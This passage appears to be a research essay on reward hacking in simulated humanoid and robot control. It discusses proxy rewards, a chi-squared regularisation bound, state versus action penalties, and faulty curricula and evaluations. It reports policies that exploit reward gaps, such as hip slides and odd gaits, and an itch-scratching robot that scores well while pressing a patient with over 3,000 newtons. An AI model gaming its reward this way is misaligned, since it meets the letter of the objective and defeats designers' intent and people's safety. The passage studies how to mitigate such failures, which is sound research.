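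For the "run" reward, ordinary human movement is a natural base. As an invented example, suppose that people in the recordings spend 10% of their time running, 5% walking faster than 1.4 m/s and 85% moving more slowly or standing. Let the true reward be 1 for running as a person does and 0 otherwise. The proxy is then a good one, with a correlation r of about 0.79 with the true reward. A hip slide is a hack because it earns a true reward of 0, less than the base's 0.10 per step.

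An ugly but upright run may not count as reward hacking. It doesn't if the designer would give it a true reward of 0.5, because it then does better than the base. The same may be true of many of the TD3 policies' odd gaits. They exploit what the reward doesn't specify, but they still do more of what the designer wanted than a person going about an ordinary day.

Laidlaw and colleagues then prove a lower limit on the change in true reward, measured in standard deviations under the base policy:

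change in true reward ≥ (1/r) × [change in proxy reward − √((1 − r²)χ²)].

The chi-squared divergence, χ², measures how far the new policy's visits differ from the base's. For each state and action, divide how often the new policy visits it by how often the base does, subtract 1, and average the result over the new policy's visits. In the invented example, with the limit converted back to reward per step, the figures are:

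| Behaviour | Proxy | True | χ² | Guaranteed change in true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All recorded movement | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0 | 0 |
| Only the fast recorded movement | 1 | 0.67 | 5.7 | At least +0.35 |
| Hip slide, seen in 0.01% of recordings | 1 | 0 | 9,999 | None |

Maximising the right-hand side rules out the slide by a wide margin. But the best policy under this objective copies all the fast movements in their recorded proportions, so it spends a third of its time walking briskly. Human data can exclude strange interpretations of a reward without showing which of two ordinary ones the designer meant.

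The formula also needs r, and calculating r requires the true reward. Laidlaw and colleagues tried a range of penalty strengths. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) keeps their definition and combines it with robust optimisation, a family of methods that optimise for the worst case.

### Regularising states instead of actions

A simpler way to keep a policy close to a base policy is to compare their action probabilities in each state. Laidlaw and colleagues argue that this is not enough when actions have lasting effects. Suppose that at each step a humanoid's base policy has a 0.1% chance of issuing a command that makes the humanoid fall and stay down, and a new policy has a 1% chance. Their action probabilities are almost the same. After 300 steps, however, the humanoid is on the floor in 26% of episodes under the base policy and 95% under the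 new one.

The same thing happened in the insulin simulation. A policy that gave slightly less insulin than the base looked similar action by action, but the patient's glucose drifted far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that no penalty of this general type on action probabilities can guarantee an improvement in true reward across all environments. They then compared penalties in practice, choosing the best strength for each. Higher numbers are better, and these are the true rewards with the χ² penalty:

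| Task | Base policy | Penalty on actions | Penalty on states | Penalty on states and actions | Trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −1.29 | −2.18 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −12.29 | −10.68 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Insulin (thousands) | −72.6 | −74.8 | −54.7 | −47.6 | −43.4 |

Penalising states and actions together beat penalising actions alone on all three tasks. Penalising states alone did worse than penalising actions alone on the traffic task, which is relevant to FB-CPR because it regularises only states. The guarantee applies to penalising states alone only if the true reward doesn't depend on actions. For a robot it does, and BFM-Zero needed separate penalties on commands.

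Like the method of Laidlaw and colleagues, FB-CPR trains a discriminator to estimate how much more common a state is under the policy than under the reference, and converts the estimate into a penalty. FB-CPR's penalty is based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which grows with the logarithm of this estimated ratio. A state that is 10 times too common receives a penalty of 2.3, and one that is 1,000 times too common receives 6.9. With χ², the penalty grows in proportion to the ratio, so the second penalty is 100 times the first. FB-CPR's regulariser therefore penalises extremely unusual states fairly lightly. Tirinzoni and colleagues credit the regulariser with compensating for underspecified rewards, but they say that a theoretical understanding of the method's parts is still lacking.

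Developers usually apply the simpler kind of penalty to language models. When they train a model on human preferences, they often penalise it for choosing words with probabilities that differ from the starting model's. Laidlaw and colleagues show why this works better for text than it would for a body. If the state is the text so far, only one sequence of words leads to each state, so a KL penalty on the words is equivalent to a KL penalty on the states. A humanoid can reach the same pose through countless sequences of commands, so the equivalence fails. Laidlaw and colleagues expect it to fail for language models too, once developers train them over long conversations or with tools.

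### Body, cost and data are proxies too

In the humanoid cases, designers expressed what they wanted through the body, the penalty on effort and the human data, as well as through the task reward. These three additions help, but like the task reward, each is a proxy for the intended behaviour.

Joint ranges and torque limits are proxies for what a person's body can do. They follow the advice to restrict the available policies, but a continuous range of policies remains, so by Skalse's theorem the reward is still hackable. The limits help by removing particular bad policies, such as violent leaps. An effort penalty is a proxy for tiredness, and it can fail in the ways Pan's group describes. For example, mechanical power is zero in a motionless crouch, even though holding one tires a person, and a small penalty on commands may be outweighed by the reward for speed. Recordings are a proxy for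 how people move, although they mainly show what people did in a motion-capture studio.

Besides the reward, a training pipeline relies on a curriculum, evaluations and often a reference motion. Bora makes the broader claim that any of these can diverge, meaning that it indicates success when the real target has not been achieved. The infeasible leg lift is the clearest example for reference motions, since no reward could make the robot balance in that pose.

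The curriculum for the same skill failed too. It increased the size of the lift whenever the average joint error was below 0.25 radians. The same kind of averaging had hidden the hip's error in the training logs. Here, it would have let the policy pass even if the hip was off by about 8 radians for 30% of the time, which is further than any hip can turn. The curriculum advanced seven times, about as fast as its rate limit allowed, and the test never blocked an advance. Bora points out that a test every policy passes does not measure skill, and recommends logging how often a curriculum's test blocks an advance.

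One of Bora's evaluations gave an implausible result without any optimisation. A simulated push of 0.5 m/s knocked over 88% of walking robots, while a push of 2.0 m/s from the same side knocked over only 50%. All the robots had started together, so each push hit them at the same point in their stride. Adding more robots would have reduced the noise without correcting this bias. When Bora randomised the timing, falls rose steadily with the strength of the push, from 3% to 47%.

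These cases support Bora's view that designers should check whatever they rely on, whether or not training optimises it. They come from one simulated robot and one training seed, but each fault has an explanation that doesn't depend on the robot. The thesis is weaker if it claims that all four failures are the same phenomenon. Hacking, in Skalse's or Laidlaw's sense, involves a search that finds the gap between proxy and target, and it can get worse as the search improves. A badly timed push test is just a mistake in the test. Keeping the policy close to human motion would not correct it, because regularisation helps only with errors that training exploits.

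### What human data add to the reward

When FB-CPR ran straight ahead on the "run" reward, the direction probably came from its recordings, and so from whoever decided what the actors should do. Most designers would be happy with this, but none specified it. A designer who wanted a limping character might have to supply recordings of limping, because the data bias the policy towards common movements.

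The same preference hurts performance on unusual tasks. Laidlaw and colleagues note that if the only way to improve on the base policy is through states it never visits, their guarantee can't help. The handstand that FB-CPR failed to do is close to this case. They also show that the guaranteed improvement may remain zero even when a better policy stays within states the base policy visits.

Relying on human data therefore loses some return, and the loss can be large. In the pandemic simulation, even with the best penalty of any kind, the policy achieved only about a fifth of the improvement that came from training on the true reward, compared with about 85% on the traffic and insulin tasks. For Meta Motivo, it's hard to separate this loss from the effect of the network's limited capacity.

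### Unnatural does not mean misaligned

An odd gait is a problem only if it conflicts with what the designer wants. If the aim is to get a parcel across a warehouse quickly and safely, a backwards hop that does so is a success. Copying human movement can also be a mistake when a robot's joints turn further than a person's.

A stronger reason for caution, from Dharna and colleagues, is that optimisation produces discoveries and exploits by the same process. In 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo played a move against the Go champion Lee Sedol that broke a convention taught to every beginner. Observers thought the operator might have made a mistake, but AlphaGo won the game and players now accept the idea. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, rediscovered the standard corner openings that people had developed over centuries, then replaced some with its own. A strong penalty for departing from human play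 would have discouraged both results.

In Go, however, winning is both the written reward and the purpose of the game, so a strange move that wins can't be a hack. The "run" reward may not cover everything the designer wants, so when a humanoid finds a surprising way to earn it, someone still has to decide whether the result is acceptable. The objection that strange motion can be a valid solution has little force for animated characters, which usually need to look human, but much more for robots.

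Naturalness is also partly subjective. In *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, the correlation between the two raters' scores was 0.83 for whether a policy had completed its task but only 0.54 for whether it had done so naturally. They disagreed less about extreme cases. On HumanoidBench, 70 of the 73 naturalness ratings were zero, and the raters were highly confident in all 73. Most people would probably agree that rocking in place isn't walking, though two raters are a very small sample.

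Safety depends much less on taste. In the same study, a robot trained to scratch a patient's itch scored well on the benchmark's reward even though it pressed on the patient's arm at one point with more than 3,000 newtons, roughly the weight of 300 kg and enough to cause severe pain. Motion capture would be a poor safeguard because it contains no forces, and a viewer might not notice the pressure on a video. A force limit addresses the danger directly, whether or not the robot moves like a person.

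### Tasks with no human recordings

Gaits are an unusually easy case because many hours of recordings exist, most viewers can spot a bad result within seconds, and a fall in simulation harms nobody. The argument for a regulariser is weaker when any of these conditions is missing.

Without human examples, a designer could use an existing policy as the reference, as long as people have checked that it behaves acceptably. Laidlaw's theorem allows a non-human reference policy but requires the proxy to track the true reward over that policy's behaviour. A cautious reference policy may also leave little room for improvement. For a task that nobody has done well, the best solution may involve states that no trusted policy has visited.

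A trusted policy can also help detect hacking, but the evidence so far is discouraging. Pan and colleagues tested detectors that compare a new policy's action probabilities with those of a trusted one. Each detector they report scored below 60% on at least one of five tasks, where guessing scores 50%. This may be partly because similar actions can lead to very different states, as in the insulin example.

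Human judgement also becomes less reliable on harder tasks. In *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, people's ratings of task completion had a correlation of 0.78 with the benchmark score for simple robot-arm tasks, but only 0.36 for patient-assistance tasks and 0.26 for humanoid tasks. The researchers suggest that success in the harder cases depends on things that are hard to see, such as contact force or forward speed in a poor gait. They recommend giving any automated judge those measurements as well as the video. A designer with no recordings to learn from would need the same measurements to limit force, speed and effort, and would have to decide what is acceptable for each.
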